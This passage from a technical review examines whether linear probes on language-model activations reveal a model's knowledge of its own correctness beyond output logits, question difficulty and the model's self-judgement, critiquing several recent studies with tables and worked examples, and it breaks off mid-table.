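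### A useful ranking behind a constant YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, removed most of the clues in an answer's text by asking for a single word. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The problems used 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 topics, giving 600 sets of premises. Each set appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change of meaning, usually a negation.

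The model answered YES on all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was 50%. But the logit margin between YES and NO tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure, using only the training structures to choose the layer.

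| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The model always answered YES because of where the cut-off was. A model choosing between YES and NO answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.1, and two invalid ones have 2.7 and 2.2. Both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones, but all four margins are positive, so the model answers YES each time. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

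Villuri and colleagues corrected this with a single cut-off. They chose the value that worked best on 29 structures, about 2.93, and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well and requires no labelled trials, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). However, the fitted number does not suit every prompt. It gave accuracies between 63% and 83% when applied to a different phrasing of the question, depending on how similar the offsets were.

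To test the explanation more widely, they varied the wording, answer labels and order of options across five models. In 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Arbitrary labels could instead reverse the ranking almost perfectly. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one option order. Changing the cut-off cannot correct a reversed ranking.

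The drop in written accuracy at 8 billion parameters has another cause: 113 of the 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Using the margin also avoids this problem.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their figures support this for the logic task, where the probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest, with an interval from just above zero to 0.019. They did not report results for the probe and margin combined, so the activations could contribute somewhat more than the difference suggests.

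The probe also gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 trials that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, or about 52 trials. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, which means that it was wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right.

### Removing the premises

A conclusion can sound false on its own, so a high score does not prove that the probe detects whether the conclusion follows from its premises. Villuri and colleagues ran the 0.6-billion-parameter model on the conclusions without premises, and again with premises from a different problem. Probes on these activations reached 0.817 and 0.828, compared with 0.962 when the premises matched. Much of the signal therefore came from the plausibility of the conclusion.

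How much the probe needed the premises depended on the kind of false conclusion. For negated conclusions, it scored 0.933 without them. When the false conclusion used the same words with their roles exchanged (as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog"), the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The 0.915 is better evidence of a logical judgement than the overall score of 0.964, because 527 of the 600 false conclusions in the main test changed only a negation.

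This test also shows that a separate encoder can be a weak control. Villuri and colleagues' encoder scored 0.642, while a probe on the model itself could score 0.817 from the conclusion alone.

Their second task removed the plausibility clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the candidate answer gives its final position, such as (−3, 2). Every false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. The position alone therefore could not show whether the answer was correct, and a probe given only the candidate answer scored exactly 0.500.

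Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. With 1,600 trials, 0.581 is probably better than chance but too low to be of much use. The probe did not score highly where the model could not do the task.

On maze paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin scored 0.587, less than half as far above chance. The probe's lead of about 0.12 is larger than any on the logic task, so the claim that the logits hold nearly all the information does not extend to these short paths.

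### When the model writes its own answer

Villuri and colleagues began with a more common design, in which the models wrote the conclusions. They first labelled a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. A probe predicted these labels on new structures with an AUROC of 0.856. A classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as length and completeness, reached 0.870, so the probe's score does not by itself show an internal signal of correctness.

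They then replaced the keyword labels with the judgements of two language models, which agreed on 99 to 100% of cases. The share of correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so about two thirds of the answers the keywords had marked correct were incorrect. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features now reached 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one. The probe reached only 0.818 and 0.837, and combining it with the features did not improve the results.

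The models often failed by writing fragments or half-conclusions, so the mistakes were visible in the text. Keyword labels added to this problem because, like ROUGE-L labels, they depend partly on an answer's length and wording. A probe that relies on length or wording can predict these labels on new structures too, so testing on new structures could not reveal that reliance.

These results do not show that the activations lack information about correctness. Surface features would be less predictive of correctness for a model whose wrong answers were as complete and fluent as its right ones.

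### What remains after controlling for confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used a different target and, in many models, found a signal that two measures of confidence did not explain. The probe had to predict the model's loss on each next token of Wikipedia text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "Canberra" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. A high loss means that the model gave that token a low probability, which is different from the model writing something false.

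The measure is a partial rank correlation. It asks whether tokens with higher probe scores also have higher loss once one has accounted for the highest probability the model gave to any token, and for the length of the activation vector. With a single control c, the formula is

r(s, ℓ | c) = (r(s, ℓ) − r(s, c) · r(ℓ, c)) / √((1 − r(s, c)²)(1 − r(ℓ, c)²))

where s is the rank of the probe score and ℓ the rank of the loss. Suppose score and loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22. More than half of the original correlation came from confidence.

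Carmichael also built this control into the linear probe's training labels. A regression predicted each token's loss from the two controls, and the label recorded whether the actual loss was higher than predicted.

In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the controls reduced the correlation between probe score and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, they removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

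A stricter version also controlled for the predictions of a small network trained on the last layer's activations. GPT-2 still had a correlation of 0.140, so the earlier layer held some information that this network did not recover from the last layer.

The remaining signal almost disappeared in some models:

| Model | Layers, attention heads | After confidence controls | After the stricter control |
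|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24, 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1B | 16, 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24, 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16, 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28, 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32, 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32, 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

The Pythia models are useful here because their developers used the same text and nearly the same training procedure at every size. All three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.10, including one trained on deduplicated text. The other six sizes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Non-linear probes did not restore the signal in the low-scoring models. The number of layers and heads cannot fully explain the low scores, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B match in both but score very differently.

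Carmichael concludes that training erases the signal in some configurations, but the final scores make the evidence for this look more stable than it is. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.314 early in training, 0.113 at step 32,000, 0.214 at step 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. Pythia 1B fell to 0.134 before recovering. Measuring at different steps could have put either model in the other group. No other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the study also does not show whether the number of layers or the number of heads matters.

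The results also depend on which controls are used. Entropy reflects how the model spreads probability over the other tokens, which confidence in a single token doesn't measure. Adding entropy as a control reduced GPT-2's score from 0.289 to 0.211. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation fell from 0.650 without controls to 0.240 with the standard ones, and to 0.103 when entropy was added. The Pythia models that had supposedly lost the signal scored about as low under the standard controls.

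The practical benefit also looks small. When the probe and confidence each flagged 20% of the answers in Carmichael's question-answering tests, the errors that only the probe caught usually made up about one in eight of all errors. Flagging answers at random would also catch some errors that confidence missed. For example, if confidence caught 40% of the errors, randomly flagging 20% of answers would catch a fifth of the other 60%, or 12% of all errors. Carmichael computed a random baseline only for next-token prediction in GPT-2, where the probe caught 14.9% of all errors that confidence did not, compared with 13.0% for random flagging. On fluent falsehoods, the probe's AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.568 in three models.

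### Why the two pictures differ

Villuri and colleagues and Carmichael agree that a probe's score overlaps heavily with the model's outputs. They differ on how much the probe adds, mainly because the outputs in their tasks differed in how directly they measured what the probe had to predict. In the logic task, the model was prompted for the same verdict that the probe had to predict. A model that computes the verdict will tend to express it in the YES and NO logits, so the margin between them is an unusually strong baseline. When a model reads Wikipedia, it isn't prompted to assess its own prediction. The highest token probability is only an indirect measure of the loss, so a probe can add more.

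The same distinction may explain part of the gain Li and colleagues found on multiple choice. Their baseline included the model's preferences among the four letters, but they did not ask the model afterwards whether its choice was right. The margin between Yes and No in its answer might have captured some of what the probe added.

A baseline near 1 also leaves little room for a probe to improve on it. On logic, the margin of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model left room for a gain of at most 0.02, whereas the multiple-choice baselines left room for gains of about 0.18 and 0.25. Model size explains less than the logic results alone suggest, because Carmichael's measure stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 in Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

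If this explanation is right, a probe should be most useful for predicting something the model hasn't been asked about. The trivia results of Kumaran and colleagues fit this. The margin between Y and N barely predicted whether a changed answer would be right, and the newline probe predicted it somewhat better.

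## Separating self-knowledge from question difficulty

Several of the results so far do not show whether a probe detects something about the model's knowledge or only the difficulty of the question. A small example shows how well a probe can do by detecting difficulty alone.

Suppose a test has 100 geography questions and 100 chemistry questions. The model gets 80 of the geography questions and 20 of the chemistry questions right. A probe gives every geography answer a score of 0.8 and every chemistry answer a score of 0.2, so its scores depend only on the topic.

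Pairing each of the 100 right answers with each of the 100 wrong ones gives 10,000 pairs. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, the right answer is about geography and the wrong one about chemistry, and the probe ranks them correctly. In 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, the topics are reversed, and the probe ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 3,200 pairs share a topic, so they tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 0.80. Within either topic, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.50.

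Testing this probe on held-out questions from the same two topics would not reveal the problem. Checking its calibration would not reveal it either, because 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. The probe would even help someone decide which answers to double-check. But a program that read only the question could give the same scores, so the 0.80 is no evidence that the model detects its own mistakes.

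Self-knowledge here means information about whether this particular model will succeed, beyond what any capable reader could infer from the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a model that is weak in history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that relies on topic would predict failure on a question about Lincoln, while one that uses the model's knowledge would predict success.

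The same problem affects research on whether models can report their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models, so success on the test did not require access to the activations.

### How much the question gives away

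Besides topic, Seo and colleagues found other shortcuts in popular question sets, including the format of the question. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in the Mintaka dataset and 40% of those that ask for a number. A model can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. A model also tends to get questions wrong when their answers change over time, such as someone's age, regardless of what else it has learned.

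Incomplete answer keys also create a shortcut. ParaRel, a set of factual questions from 31 domains, includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The key accepts only "physics", so "mathematics" counts as wrong even though he worked in both. If many questions about people's fields have this fault, a probe can score well by recognising that kind of question and predicting an error.

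To estimate how much such shortcuts contribute, Seo and colleagues gave each question to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. They trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. sBERT holds few facts and has no access to Llama's activations, so the classifier has to rely on the question. They call its score the approximate question-side effect, or AQE. They then assume that the contributions of the question and the model add up:

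A(question and model) ≈ A(question) + A(model)

Here A is a performance score such as AUROC. The left side is the score of a probe on Llama's activations, and A(question) is the AQE. Subtracting the AQE from the probe's score gives the model's part. The probe was a small three-layer network, not a linear probe, and its input was the activation at the point where the answer begins.

They also built stricter versions of four datasets. Three of them tested the probe on topics that were absent from its training data. The stricter Mintaka also left out yes-or-no and numerical questions, and the stricter HotpotQA left out questions that compare two things. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, with differences computed from unrounded scores:

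| Dataset | Version | Probe | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | Stricter | 0.703 | 0.575 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.806 | 0.701 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA | Stricter | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | Stricter | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain | Original | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
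| Explain | Stricter | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On the original ParaRel, the probe scored 0.888, which is 0.388 above chance. A classifier with no access to Llama's activations achieved 84% of that margin. Both scores fell sharply on new topics. Judging the probe by the 0.888 alone would badly overestimate what it could detect about Llama.

Seo and colleagues conclude that with fewer shortcuts available, probes draw more on information about the model. The ParaRel and HotpotQA results fit this. Mintaka hardly changed, though, and on Explain, where the model has to write a description of a person, place or work, the difference fell by more than half. (The paper gives 0.085 for the original Mintaka and 0.122 for the original HotpotQA, but the scores it reports for the probe and the question give 0.104 for both.)

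The assumption that the two parts add up is hard to defend. On the geography and chemistry test, a probe that read perfect self-knowledge and ignored the topic would have an AUROC of 1. The question-only classifier's AUROC is 0.80, so the formula would attribute only 0.20 to self-knowledge, even though the probe's full 0.50 above chance came from it. Self-knowledge and topic overlap as predictors, and subtraction attributes all of the overlap to the question.

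Seo and colleagues present their method as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides credit between factors. A full Shapley analysis would average each factor's contribution over both orders in which the factors can be added. Self-knowledge adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after the topic, so its share would be 0.35.

The formula can also overstate self-knowledge. sBERT can recognise that a question is about a film, but it is probably worse than Llama at telling a famous film from an obscure one. The formula counts as self-knowledge any information about difficulty that Llama's activations contain and sBERT misses. The differences in the table are therefore rough estimates, and the true contribution of self-knowledge could be larger or smaller.

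A much simpler measure beat the probe on three of the four stricter datasets, all except Explain. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities it gave to candidates for the first token. This measure had an AUROC of 0.731 on the stricter ParaRel, slightly above the probe, but only 0.692 on the original, where the probe had 0.888. They argue that so few probabilities can carry little information about the topic, so the measure must mostly reflect the model. That does not quite follow, because a model may be less confident on hard questions in general.

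### One model gains little, another a lot

Researchers can also include the obvious properties of the question in the baseline and check whether activations still help. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known facts, 33% of those about obscure facts, and 20% of those about events after its training data was supposed to end.

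Kazei fitted linear probes to the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. The four baselines ranged from word frequencies to a combination of the question's length, dates, domain and category (well-known, obscure or recent). The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the best baseline in each case:

| Questions | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
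| All | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 points |
| Well-known and obscure facts | 81.8% | 84.8% | 3.0 points |
| Obscure facts only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

On the full set, 70.0% of the model's answers are wrong, so a classifier that always predicts "wrong" is 70.0% accurate. The probe's accuracy is 12.4 points higher, but the best baseline achieves 10 points of that gain. The probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds, and Kazei reports the best of 29 layers, so we should expect small gains even if the activations add no information. In repeated subsamples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gain on the full set remained, but the gains within the smaller groups were consistent with zero.

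The baseline for the full set is strict, because a person assigned the categories partly by how hard the questions should be. The probe beat a baseline of word frequencies alone by 5.7 points on that set. Still, a probe that reads self-knowledge should beat a three-way guess at difficulty by more than this one did.

The result from this model does not generalise. When Kazei ran the same comparison on two public datasets, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added far more. On TriviaQA, the probe beat the best prompt baseline by 21.3 points for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of widely varying fame, the gains were 24.9 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

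Llama declined to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, and the labels did not separate refusals from wrong answers. A probe that detected an upcoming refusal would therefore have predicted many of the failures. But with refusals removed, Llama's gain on PopQA was still 20.8 points. Kazei suggests that the cause may be Meta's training of the Llama 3 models, which included teaching them to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Testing this would require comparing two versions of a model that differ only in that training.

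Some of Llama's large gain could still come from question difficulty. Word counts don't distinguish a celebrity's name from a minor official's, but a language model's activations might. Qwen's activations should also hold some of this information, yet they added little on the same dataset, so fame is unlikely to explain the whole contrast between the two models.

A baseline can also include an estimate of how hard each question is for the model. Kumaran and colleagues added P(IK), the predicted chance that Gemma can answer a question, to their behavioural measures. The newline probe still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer and whether the second answer would be right. The likelihood-ratio χ² was 102 for changing the answer and 99 for the second answer being right, and any value above 4 would be significant at the 5% level.

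Even this result does not fully rule out question difficulty as the explanation, because the P(IK) values came from a probe and contain errors. A second measure of difficulty with different errors can still improve on a baseline that includes a noisy one.

### Comparing answers to the same question

A within-question comparison removes the need to measure difficulty. Researchers sample several answers to each question, pair every right answer with every wrong answer to the same question, and count how often the probe scores the right one higher. A probe that uses only information about the question gives both answers the same score, so it gets 50%.

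If three of four sampled answers are right, the question gives three pairs. An even split gives four, and a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong gives none. The comparison therefore covers only questions the model answers correctly some of the time.

In Kirin's test on the first 48 tokens of Ouro-RLTT's logic solutions, the probe's advantage depended heavily on the baseline. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token log-probabilities. Ouro-RLTT fails more often on puzzles with longer prompts and longer proofs, and those two lengths alone had an AUROC of 0.686. When Kirin added them to the baseline, the gain from the activations shrank from 0.243 to 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162.

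Kirin added this check only after the first result was known, so a second experiment fixed the analysis in advance and used 1,164 new puzzles that each needed three or four steps of proof. The baseline combined token log-probabilities with six facts about each puzzle, such as the number of rules and which option was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.681, and the activations alone reached 0.683. Combining the baseline with the activations gave 0.734.

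That gain of 0.053 was borderline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. When Kirin varied how the software assigned questions to folds, the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 arrangements. Only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong, which limits the precision of any estimate.

The within-question comparison gave a clearer result. Among 73 pairs of right and wrong answers from 43 held-out puzzles, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Kirin also rotated the held-out set to use every puzzle, and the probe ranked 71% of the resulting 237 pairs correctly. Difficulty is identical within each pair, so the probe must be detecting something about the attempt.

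Kirin found that the timing of the model's final answer could plausibly explain the probe's results. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt reached its final answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the pairs in which the wrong attempt took as long or longer. In nearly every case, the model reached its final answer after the 48 tokens that the probe read, so the probe may be picking up early signs that the model is rushing. Those signs would give information about the attempt, but detecting them would not amount to judging whether its reasoning is sound.

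Those signs are also visible in the text. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa ranked 72% correctly. On all 237 pairs, DeBERTa and the probe both ranked 74% correctly when Kirin scored every answer with a version of each that had not trained on that answer's puzzle.

The comparison therefore separates information about the attempt from information about the question, but it does not show that the activations contain anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

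The result has also not carried over to other settings so far. On grade-school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and on a sister model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% of 102 logic pairs correctly. Both intervals include 50%. The second test was also poor because most of the openings Kirin inspected contained no reasoning yet, only invented additions to the list of answer options.

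Within-question comparison has a limitation too, because holding the question fixed removes some self-knowledge along with difficulty. Suppose a model's activation at the question mark shows that it never learned the capital of Palau. That would be self-knowledge, but every answer the model gives to this question follows the same activation, so a probe reading that activation scores them all equally. To look for this kind of self-knowledge, researchers compare different models on the same question.

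### Predicting one model from another

A self-probe predicts a target model's correctness from that model's activations, while an external probe predicts it from another model's activations. If both models are given the same question, both probes can use the question's difficulty. Only the self-probe has direct access to the target model's knowledge.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made a similar comparison with whole language models as predictors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether each of the two would answer questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, correctly. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the target's answer. The AUROCs were as follows:

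| Target | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When the answer was visible, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This is unsurprising because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly, which helps it detect Llama's mistakes. Hiding the answer removed that advantage, and the two models then predicted Llama's correctness about equally well. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness.

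Qwen is the better predictor for both targets, which could hide a small self-advantage. Averaging over the two targets cancels out Qwen's overall advantage. With only the question visible, self-prediction averages 0.755 and cross-prediction about 0.743. Two pairs of smaller models show differences of 0.009 and 0.005 in the same direction. These results are weak evidence of a self-advantage, because two fine-tuning runs in which Qwen 2.5 7B predicted itself differed by 0.011.

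Without fine-tuning, a model can be poor at predicting whether its own answers are correct. Mistral 7B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.633, while Qwen3-8B predicted Mistral 7B's with 0.844. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models in this comparison, so a predictor's general ability mattered far more than whether it was judging its own answers.

These experiments test what a model can learn or report about itself, which is different from what its activations contain. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested the activations directly in *Masked by Consensus*. They fitted linear probes to activations at the last question token of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. They also used an embedding model as an external source of vectors representing the text.

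On the full test sets, their results agree with those of Xiao and colleagues. In mathematics, external probes did as well as self-probes. On factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe beat the best external probe. But Gemma may simply represent questions better, since its activations were usually also the best external source for predicting the other two models.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to self-probes, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Llama's activations perfectly indicated whether Llama would be right, an external probe on them could predict Qwen's correctness on factual questions with about 80% accuracy, without any information about Qwen. Llama's self-knowledge would then be mistaken for knowledge of Qwen,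 and Qwen's self-probe would seem to have no advantage.

They therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. Self-probes now beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

### What the 5% gap measures

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is not a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. It is the share of the external probe's remaining room for improvement that the self-probe closes:

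(self − external)/(1 − external)

If the external probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the result is 0.025/0.50, or 5%. The actual differences were similarly small. In a version of the analysis that added the larger Qwen3-32B as another external source, the three original models' self-probes led by an average of 0.015 to 0.034 across layers, and seven of the nine leads were statistically significant.

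Each percentage is the lead as a share of the external probe's distance from a perfect score, so the two figures together give both probes' AUROCs. On the disagreement questions, the best external probes scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, and the self-probes between about 0.50 and 0.57. On the full factual datasets, the same self-probes scored between about 0.74 and 0.80. At the best layer instead of the average one, the leads grew to between 0.030 and 0.081, but the self-probes stayed below 0.6. So even if the advantage is real, these probes are too inaccurate to use for deciding which of two disagreeing models is right.

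One objection is that disagreement questions are unusual, perhaps because they are harder or near the limits of the models' knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that this should reduce the performance of both kinds of probe equally, but the external probes' performance fell more.

That reply leaves out another way these questions are unusual. When the two models disagree, the target is right exactly when the external model is wrong. During training, an external probe learns to treat signs of the external model's success as signs of the target's success, because the two usually go together. On the disagreement questions they never do, so the same signs point to the wrong verdict. The restriction to these questions is meant to remove the benefit of the external probe's shortcut, but it makes the shortcut harmful.

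A self-probe can then outperform external probes even if it predicts poorly. Llama's self-probe on TriviaQA appears to be an example, with an implied AUROC of about 0.50 against 0.49 for the best external probe. Such a lead is still some evidence of model-specific information, because this kind of handicap arises only if the external model's activations predict its own success better than the target's. But the size of the lead does not measure how much the target's activations contribute.

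A fairer test would split all the questions by whether the external model answered correctly, then compare self-probes and external probes within each group. The external model's correctness is constant within a group, so it cannot help or hurt a probe's predictions of which of those questions the target model got right. This test would use every question, including the large majority on which the models agree.

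The handicap applies to both factual questions and mathematics, so it is a less likely explanation for the contrast between them. In the factual datasets, the self-probe's lead was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this is where each model retrieves what it happens to have memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on structure that any model can detect. External probes were better on GSM1K, a set of grade-school maths problems, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of these questions.

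Another of their experiments shows how much of the signal comes from the names and nouns in a question. They replaced each question with a sentence that only listed them and fitted probes to the target's activations on that sentence. These probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original above-chance performance on the factual datasets, but none of it on GSM1K. Correct answers are evidently more common when the names are familiar. A name can be familiar because it is famous, which any model could detect, or because the target in particular has learned about it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because it used only the target's own activations. A natural next step would be to run the same sentences through an external model.

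## Separating correctness from the model's own opinion

Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation for a probe's accuracy, but the probe may still be detecting the model's opinion of each answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, because models endorse their right answers more often than their wrong ones. A probe trained on correctness labels can therefore learn to predict the model's opinion and still do well on held-out data.

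Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma endorsed 98% of its right trivia answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe that reproduced only these verdicts would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one 31% of the time (0.98 × 0.32), rank them the wrong way round 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.68), and tie them otherwise. Its AUROC for correctness would be 0.65, based entirely on the model's opinion.

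### The cases where the two disagree

Crossing correctness with self-judgement gives four kinds of answer:

| Kind | Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Model's verdict | Score from a pure correctness signal | Score from a pure self-judgement signal | Share of Gemma's trivia answers (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, endorsed | Canberra | Correct | High | High | 74% |
| B: right, rejected | Canberra | Incorrect | High | Low | 2% |
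| C: wrong, endorsed | Sydney | Correct | Low | High | 17% |
| D: wrong, rejected | Sydney | Incorrect | Low | Low | 8% |

Correctness and the model's own judgement both rank a right answer that the model endorsed above a wrong answer that it rejected. If the model gave both answers the same verdict, its judgement ranks them equally. The two signals give opposite rankings only when the model rejected the right answer and endorsed the wrong one. This happens in about 1% of pairs of Gemma's trivia answers, so an ordinary AUROC would hardly show which signal the probe follows.

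Lu (2026) built a test from these conflict cases in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a film character. Each model tried each question eight times. Lu kept the questions that produced both right and wrong answers, picked one of each at random, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu then kept a pair only if both judgements were confident, with a probability of "Yes" of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7.

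The activations come from the last token of the answer, where the prompt ends. Lu asked for a judgement separately, so the activations cannot reflect that request.

### Three directions

Lu worked with differences between average activations and did not fit a logistic regression. With m_A as the average activation for answers of kind A, and so on, the directions are

mixed = m_A − m_D

self-judgement = [(m_A − m_B) + (m_C − m_D)] / 2

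correctness = [(m_A − m_C) + (m_B − m_D)] / 2

The self-judgement direction comes from comparing endorsed with rejected answers, separately among right answers and wrong ones, and averaging the two results. The correctness direction comes from comparing right with wrong answers, separately among endorsed answers and rejected ones. The mixed direction is the sum of the other two.

Lu also computed a correctness-only direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right answers. This direction needs no self-judgement labels, so it is closest to what researchers usually do. Each question supplies one right and one wrong answer, so anything the question adds equally to both activations cancels out.

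To interpret these directions, Lu assumes that an activation is a sum of separate contributions:

x = o·c + s·e + o·s·i + noise

Here o is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is 1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. The vectors c and e are the contributions of correctness and endorsement. The vector i is any effect specific to the combination of the two, and it cancels out of all three directions.

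Take c = (1, 1), e = (0, 3) and i = 0. The average activations are then A = (1, 4), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −4). Multiplying each by a direction gives its score:

| Direction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, (2, 8) | 34 | −14 | 14 | −34 |
| Self-judgement, (0, 6) | 24 | −12 | 12 | −24 |
| Correctness, (2, 2) | 10 | −2 | 2 | −10 |

All three directions rank the wrong but endorsed answer (C) above the right but rejected one (B). The mixed direction does this whenever endorsement contributes a longer vector than correctness does. The correctness direction does it because c and e overlap in its second coordinate, so that coordinate also responds to endorsement, which has three times the effect of correctness there.

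The correctness-only direction can tilt further towards self-judgement. If the model endorses three quarters of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, that direction is (2, 5) instead of (2, 2).

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means here

In conflict cases, the model rejects every right answer and endorses every wrong one. The correctness and self-judgement labels are exact opposites, so the two AUROCs for any set of scores add up to 1. Suppose two right but rejected answers score 1 and 3, and two wrong but endorsed answers score 2 and 4. The right answer scores higher in only one of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for correctness and 0.75 for self-judgement.

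Lu computed the directions on one subject and applied them to conflict cases from the other. The AUROCs are averages over layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth:

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness-only direction ranks wrong, endorsed above right, rejected | Self-judgement direction predicts self-judgement | Correctness direction predicts correctness |
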